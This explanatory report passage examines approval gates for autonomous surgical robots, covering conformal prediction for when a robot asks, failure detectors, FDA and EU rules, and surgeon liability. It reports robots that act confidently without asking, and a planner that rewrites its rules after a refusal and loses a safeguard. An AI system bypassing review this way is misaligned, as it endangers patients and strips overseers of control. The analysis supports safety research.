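On a rabbit cadaver, that program typically jumped to the final phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds. In the live animals, its choice matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of the control steps, so the surgeon selected the phase by pressing a key. This reverses the approval gate, since the person chooses each phase and the robot works out the movement. As a further protection, the electric cutting current could flow only if the jaws were closed, the network had signaled for it twice in a row, and an operator's safety switch allowed it, among other conditions.

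The same study gives a reason to be cautious about accuracy scores such as SRT-H's 97%, because a network can score better on recordings and still be more dangerous when it controls the robot. As the researchers retrained more of their network's image-processing part, it matched recorded movements slightly better, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

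Other follow-up work aims to obtain more training data. *SurgVIL* (2026), which shares an author with SRT-H, trains robots on ordinary surgical videos. The rabbit study gives a position error of 6 to 12 mm for such video-based methods, which seems too large for work close to an artery.

### Waiting for the surgeon to finish

A robot that assists the surgeon may not need to ask at all if it can tell when the surgeon is ready. The humanoid robot in *RoboAssist*, as described earlier, waits for evidence that the surgeon's own step is complete. Its language-model planner lists the surgeon's steps separately from the robot's tasks, and each task can depend on one or more of those steps:

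g = τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ

Each τ is 1 for a confirmed step and 0 otherwise. The robot may start the task only when g is 1, so it waits if any step is unconfirmed.

The planner also predicts what the surgeon will do next. A prediction can't set τ to 1, so it can only lead the robot to prepare, not trigger a handover. For example, the robot could save time by collecting gauze while the surgeon is still disinfecting the skin, but it would then wait to hand it over.

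In simulated operations, RoboAssist completed six of seven tasks that involved several objects. An otherwise similar planner without the two lists completed five, and a fixed script completed four. When the researchers changed the order of delivery partway through a task, RoboAssist succeeded in 13 of 16 trials, the planner without the lists in nine, and the script in none.

These results don't isolate the effect of waiting, and the study didn't report how often the robot wrongly detected that the surgeon had finished. If the software mistakes a pause for the end of disinfection, τ becomes 1 and the robot goes ahead without asking. This error is less serious for a robot that delivers gauze than for one that cuts tissue.

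The safety tests also suggest that a vision-language model would be too slow to trigger an emergency stop. The model used to detect people coming too close took 4.8 seconds to respond, while the force sensors took 0.02 seconds.

### When the surgeon's instruction is unclear

Language models can also plan a robot's actions from a surgeon's spoken request. SuFIA, described earlier, does this and returns control when it cannot continue. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that researchers have used such models to put the steps of blood suction in order. An unclear request can cause these planners to fail even if they interpret the scene perfectly.

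*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a program that checks whether an instruction to the robot is ambiguous. A language model rates each instruction five times with different prompts, on a scale from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). One prompt looks for vague wording and another for ambiguity that could injure the patient. The program compares the ratings, and how much they differ, with those for instructions that people have already labelled, then classifies the new instruction as clear, ambiguous or uncertain. The robot can ask for clarification if the instruction is ambiguous or uncertain.

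One ambiguous instruction, "Adjust the position slightly and proceed", doesn't give a distance or direction. The better of two language models correctly identified 17 of 20 ambiguous instructions and 16 of 20 clear ones. But both models caught only three of the five ambiguities that could have endangered a patient. Five examples are too few for a reliable rate, but failing to ask would do the most harm in these cases.

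A related system, in *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025), also uses the camera image. It compares each case with 120 labelled pairs of instructions and images. This should help with an instruction such as "hold that", which is clear if only one suitable object is in view.

### Calculating when to ask

Both systems use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a program's confidence into a rule with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a household robot should ask a person to choose its next action. A language model proposes four possible actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives its confidence in each. The method then works as follows:

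1. Collect N example scenes and have a person mark the correct action in each one.
2. For each scene, calculate a score of 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the correct action. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. In a new scene, keep every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − q.

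If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks the person to choose. The method guarantees that:

P(the correct action is among the options kept) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose there are 19 example scenes and ε is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 30%.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new scene's score together with the scores of the 19 examples. If the new scene is the same kind of scene as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The method leaves out the correct action only if the new score is in one of the two worst places, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

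Here is how the rule might work with the yellow ring, using invented confidences:

| Scene | Extract the ring | Move to the peg | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ring is free | 4% | 91% | Move | The robot moves, correctly |
| The ring is on a peg and partly hidden | 48% | 44% | Extract, move | The robot asks |
| The ring is on a peg, but the software reports it as free | 4% | 91% | Move | The robot moves, wrongly |

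The model receives the same information in the first and last scenes, so its confidence is the same. The guarantee allows errors like the one in the last scene as long as they occur in no more than 10% of scenes.

Robots that follow this rule may still ask often. Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which they withheld from the model. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. A robot with a weaker language model has to ask more often. In another task, GPT-3.5 would have needed help in 86% of cases to meet the target, while the original model needed it in 67%.

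Long operations make this harder. With an error rate of 10% per action, the chance of leaving out the correct action at least once in 42 independent actions is 1 − 0.9⁴², or about 99%. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one example and use the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the error rate ε applies to the whole task rather than to each action.

The drawback is that each operation provides only one example. With N examples, the smallest usable error rate is 1/(N + 1). Below that, the method has to keep every option, so the robot always asks. If surgeons used all 34 of SRT-H's training gallbladders as examples, the lowest error rate they could guarantee would be 1 in 35, or about 2.9%. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would require at least 999 operations.

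### When the next patient is different

The ranking argument fails if the new patient differs from the example patients in a way that affects the scores. Suppose a hospital calibrates its robot on patients with ordinary anatomy and sets ε at 5%. Then 10% of its new patients have unusual anatomy, for whom the method leaves out the correct action 40% of the time. The overall error rate is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

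This is well above the promised 5%, and nothing in the calculation warns the surgeon, because the robot uses the same threshold for everyone.

Adding patients with unusual anatomy to the examples would restore the overall guarantee but might not protect those patients. Error rates of 1.1% for ordinary patients and 40% for the others still average about 5%. To protect them, the hospital would have to calibrate the robot separately for each group, which requires enough examples of rare anatomy and a way to recognise it before the robot acts.

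Differences like this are common in surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* warns that programs developed at one hospital may perform worse with other hospitals' patients or equipment. In the rabbit experiment, the researchers blamed the change of endoscope for the phase program's failure. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) applies the method to predicting instrument paths and discusses how hard it is to keep the guarantee valid on real surgical data.

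Ren and colleagues say their guarantee also requires that the description of the scene include all the relevant objects, that the person answer correctly, and that the robot be able to carry out the chosen action. Their tests show why the last condition matters. In an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, meeting the 85% target, but completed the task in only 76%. In surgery, even if the guarantee covered the choice to clip the left tube, it wouldn't cover a clip applier closing on both tubes.

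### Confident errors

The main weakness of asking only when unsure is that the robot does not ask when it is confident but wrong. In the Verona experiment, the person saw the planner's proposal to move the yellow ring too early and refused it. In the last scene in the table above, the robot would make the same mistake without first showing anyone its plan.

Asking less often could still be safer if it helps the surgeon pay attention. Let *m* be the share of bad proposals that the surgeon misses when approving every action. For a robot that asks only when unsure, let *h* be the share of bad proposals that it makes confidently, and *m′* the share that the surgeon misses among those it asks about. The share that gets through is then:

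h + (1 − h)m′

Suppose the robot makes 13 bad proposals, is confident about two of them and so doesn't ask, and the surgeon misses 2% of the rest. On average, about 2.2 bad actions get through. A surgeon who reviewed every action and missed 5% of the bad ones would let through only 0.65. But if reviewing every action made the surgeon miss 30%, 3.9 would get through, and asking only when unsure would be safer. Even if the surgeon caught every bad action the robot asked about, asking only when unsure would be safer only if *h* were smaller than *m*.

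Other measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. Empleo and colleagues train several versions of a suturing program and return control to the surgeon when their predictions suggest an unfamiliar situation. If all the versions learned the same mistake from the same demonstrations, they could all predict the same wrong movement. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* describes a robot that changes its speed according to its confidence. Slowing down would give the surgeon more time to intervene, but the robot wouldn't slow down if it were confident in a wrong movement.

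A separate program can instead check whether the movement is having the expected result. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, argue that a robot's confidence alone isn't enough to detect failures. With a cable-driven instrument, for example, the network may send a sensible command, but the instrument may not move as commanded.

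Their detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given command. During a task, it measures how far the actual image departs from this pattern. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers run the robot until they have a number of successful attempts, record the largest departure in each, and apply Ren and colleagues' ranking rule to these values.

The researchers tested the detector on four tasks, including picking up a needle in simulation and pulling back tissue with a physical da Vinci Research Kit. Some failures occurred naturally, and the researchers caused others, for example by freezing the camera image or making the gripper drop a ring. Using the cameras near the instrument tips, the detector caught 95.6% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs. When they trained it four times from different random starting points,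 it caught an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms in an average of 4.7% of successful runs.

The mathematical guarantee limits how often the detector interrupts a successful run, but not how often it misses a failure, because the threshold comes only from successful runs. The detection rate could be much lower for kinds of failure that the researchers didn't test. The alarm also came about one second after the failure began, on average, which may be soon enough to save a slipping needle but too late to stop a cut.

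Actions that can't be undone probably need a surgeon's approval, even when the robot is confident. A robot like SRT-H could place clips by itself, ask when it is unsure, and always stop for approval before cutting. The surgeon would then make at least two decisions per gallbladder removal, and could check the tube between the scissors against the anatomy before answering.

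## What do regulators require, and who answers for an approved action?

In the United States and the European Union, the rules for surgical robots mostly concern whether the device is safe enough to sell and whether a person can supervise and stop it. Neither has a general rule that the robot must wait for a person's approval before it acts.

An approval gate usually becomes binding indirectly. The manufacturer builds it into the robot and describes it to the regulator, which judges the robot on that description. The FDA, for instance, cleared CUVIS-joint as a robot that mills bone according to a plan the surgeon has approved. A manufacturer that wanted to remove the approval step would probably need a new clearance, because US rules require one for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

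### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell a robotically assisted surgical device. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists its main subjects, including delays between command and movement, control of the instruments' position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. The list does not include a test of how well surgeons judge a robot's proposals.

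The FDA's draft guidance covers teleoperated systems under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). It excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA notes that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. Medmarc, an insurer, believes this is the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre. The first surgical robot in the US, ROBODOC, helped replace a hip in Sacramento in 1992. It milled the bone by itself, so the draft might not cover it.

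It is unclear whether the draft covers a robot with an approval gate. The surgeon's supervision suggests that it does, but the robot also makes its own plan, which suggests otherwise. In slides for a military health research symposium, the FDA defines autonomous devices as those that perform tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. STAR, which sewed a series of stitches in phantoms after one approval, seems to fit that definition. A robot that needs approval before every grasp is harder to classify, because the human intervenes so often.

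The FDA last set out its thinking in a 2015 discussion paper, reproduced by FDAnews (2015), when the problem barely existed. The agency explained that the devices then on sale weren't really robots because the surgeon guided them. It also described each device as part of a larger system that includes staff, patients, hospitals and other products. That view suits approval gates well because their safety depends on the person as much as on the machine.

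AdvaMed, the trade association for medical device companies, asked the FDA in a 23 November letter to make the 2026 draft guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. RAPS reports in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* that industry and patient groups also want the agency to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align it with other FDA guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation.

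None of these requests concerns human approval, which makes sense because the draft leaves out autonomous robots. The question about simulation could still matter for approval gates, because manufacturers would need to know whether the FDA accepts catch rates measured in a simulator.

Even final FDA guidance contains recommendations that don't legally bind manufacturers. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has included AI and surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

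### The December workshop

The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. It invited manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and others to share their experience, according to the agency's page for *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). The agenda included four broad questions, as Medmarc describes it:

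- What terms should people use for these devices?
- What are the main technical considerations?
- What are the probable benefits and risks of autonomy and remote operation?
- How should future policy deal with devices that are still in development?

The choice of terms could decide whether a robot that waits for human approval counts as autonomous. The assessment of its benefits and risks will depend on whether the FDA compares it with an unsupervised robot or with a surgeon.

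RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. The workshop created no new requirements.

In August 2026, the US health research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots for treating strokes, according to Medmarc. Stroke treatment would be a hard test for approval gates because delay harms the patient.

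### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI deals more directly with autonomy. It proposes assessing risk on two scales, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from providing information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. Scrutiny would increase as a device moved up either scale.

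An approval gate would presumably lower a robot's score for autonomy but not its score for harm, because cutting the wrong duct injures the patient just as badly when a surgeon has approved the cut. It is harder to judge how far the autonomy score should fall, because if surgeons miss many bad proposals, a robot with a gate behaves more like an autonomous one than its design suggests.

The paper also states that devices patients use themselves may need stricter controls, because people without medical training are less able to recognise errors. Surgeons have this training, but they may still be unable to recognise an error in a registration or in the robot's hidden path.

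The FDA also requested comments on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps towards a goal. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists autonomous multi-step action, use of external tools and fewer opportunities for review among the agency's concerns. Plan approval in surgery also reduces opportunities for review.

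The FDA (2026) accepted comments on its paper until 19 October. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but requests refinements, and argues that clinician oversight should be central to the framework. As Katten notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA's paper proposes no policy and is neither draft nor final guidance. It covers only generative AI, so it would probably apply to a robot like SuFIA, whose language model writes the plans, but not to the Verona planner.

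The Verona planner raises a different regulatory problem because it rewrites its own rules after a refusal. SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, notes that current device classifications assume fixed functions. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to agree in advance to certain software changes and to the tests each change must pass. The Verona planner would be hard to fit into such an agreement, because it learns new rules during the task and can lose a safeguard in the process.

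### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about what a supervisor must be able to do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. Robots that cut tissue inside the body need such an assessment.

The manufacturer has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

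- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A robot could meet these requirements without asking for approval if a surgeon watched it and could stop it in time. But when an action is irreversible, like a cut, the power to override it is useful only before the robot moves. Article 14 therefore gives manufacturers a good reason to add an approval step, even though it doesn't mention one.

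The same article does require approval before action in one case, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The legislators could have written a similar rule for surgery but did not.

The requirement about automation bias is probably the hardest to meet. A warning in the manual might make surgeons aware of the bias, but wrong advice has misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI.

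### How the AI Act meets the device rules

Surgical robots must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. A single assessment covers both laws, and the independent body that examines the device also checks the AI requirements.

The device rules require manufacturers first to make the design itself as safe as possible, then to add protective measures such as alarms, and only then to rely on warnings and training. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of user error, taking into account users' training and working conditions. A manufacturer could therefore hardly address every hazard by telling the surgeon to read each proposal carefully. If a forbidden zone or a fixed constraint can prevent the error, the manufacturer should use that first.

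Some robots may fall outside the AI Act. Its recitals, which explain how to read the law, exclude systems that follow only rules written by people but include systems that reason from encoded knowledge to solve a task. A bone mill that uses a fixed control file to convert a plan into cutter movements might therefore not count as AI. The Verona planner probably would count, especially once it has learned rules from examples.

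Hospitals also have a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital that scheduled one surgeon to supervise two robots at once would have difficulty arguing that it had met this duty.

The AI Act doesn't yet impose these duties on medical devices. Its original text set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for high-risk AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. Under that proposal, surgical robots would be subject to requirements like those in Article 14 only if the Commission added them to the device rules.

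The table compares the four texts:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Approval before action | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on surgical robots | Draft recommendations | Not a condition for coverage | Covers robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Questions for comment | No requirement | No requirement, but proposes more scrutiny for more autonomy |
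| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Only for remote biometric identification | Required, with the power to override and stop |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | No general requirement | No general requirement, but manufacturers must reduce risks, including user errors |

### The case for holding the surgeon responsible

Many people would say that a surgeon who approves an action is responsible for it. The surgeon knows the patient, can refuse, and makes the last decision before the instrument moves. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who answers for the operation.

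Approval also fits the existing legal arrangement, in which the FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Medical robotics* that a highly autonomous robot would be practising medicine as well as serving as a device. If a surgeon approves the plan, the medical decision remains with a licensed professional.

Philosophers discuss this as "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

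An approval gate helps meet both conditions but guarantees neither. The Verona robot stops when the surgeon refuses, but it can't respond to the reason for the refusal if its program has no fact representing that reason. A gate also makes it easy to find out who approved an action, but it doesn't show that this person understood what the robot was about to do.

### When the surgeon takes the blame for the machine

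The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little real control can likewise absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

A fatal accident in Arizona shows how this can happen. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators also blamed the driver's inattention, but they criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers.

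The driver was supervising the car, whereas a surgeon at an approval gate has explicitly agreed to the action. That makes the surgeon easier to blame, even though the surgeon may have had no better chance of noticing the error. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. If most competent specialists would have made the same mistake, it seems unfair to blame it on one surgeon's carelessness.

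Defenders of approval can argue that nobody forces surgeons to use the robot, and that a surgeon who can't judge its plans should operate by hand. This is reasonable when surgeons know the limits of their own checking, but they have no measurements of how often they catch faulty plans. A hospital that has bought the robot may also expect surgeons to use it.

Surgeons may also have a legal incentive to approve a robot's plan. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had about 2,000 US adults judge, as jurors might, doctors who had followed or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably if they followed the advice. Participants showed no similar preference for doctors who rejected advice to give non-standard care. The study concerned drug doses, but a surgeon might reasonably fear having to explain why they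 rejected a robot's plan that turned out to be right.

US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians from FDA regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A surgical robot wouldn't qualify, but the same test could help a court decide how much weight to give a surgeon's approval. A surgeon who can see the ring, the peg and the planner's facts can review the basis for a move. If the robot shows only "cut the left tube", the surgeon can still check the anatomy but can't review how the network chose that action.

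### What the manufacturer and the hospital answer for

The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* lists the surgeon, the hospital, the AI's developers and the hardware manufacturer as parties who might be responsible. No court appears to have ruled on an action that a surgical robot proposed and a surgeon approved. Under ordinary US law, a court would probably start by asking whether the surgeon acted as a reasonable surgeon would have, whether the robot was defective, and whether the hospital was careless.

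Suppose a robot proposes cutting a tube that is in fact the main bile duct. If the duct was clearly visible, a reasonable surgeon should have refused. If instead the surgeon approved a correct cut but the scissors closed somewhere else, the fault lies with the robot, because the approval never covered that movement. If the hospital let an untrained surgeon run the robot, it may share the blame in either case.

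US law gives manufacturers some protection from liability. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, they can usually meet their duty to warn about a device by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The US Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* also blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. The decision generally doesn't block claims over devices, such as CUVIS-joint, that the FDA cleared because they resemble existing ones.

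The closest case involves teleoperation. In 2008, a surgeon in Washington State removed a patient's prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised operation of this kind, and the patient suffered serious complications. A jury found in favour of the manufacturer, but in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury that the manufacturer also had a duty to warn the hospital. The court reasoned that the hospital needs to know the risks because it decides which surgeons may use the robot.

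The same reasoning could apply to approval gates. If a manufacturer knew that surgeons miss more bad proposals after two hours of use, warning only the surgeon might not be enough, because the hospital sets the schedule and could limit session length.

European law will soon make it harder for manufacturers to use the surgeon's approval as a defence against a patient's claim. New product liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. If someone else, such as a surgeon, contributed to the harm, that doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, though national law may let the manufacturer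 recover part of the compensation from the surgeon or the hospital.

In any of these disputes, the robot's records would be important evidence. If the log contained only the word "yes" and a time, the surgeon would look responsible for everything that followed. The Verona program already stores the facts behind each answer, which could show that the camera had missed a ring. A fair record would also include what was on the screen, how long the surgeon had to decide, and the path the instrument actually took.
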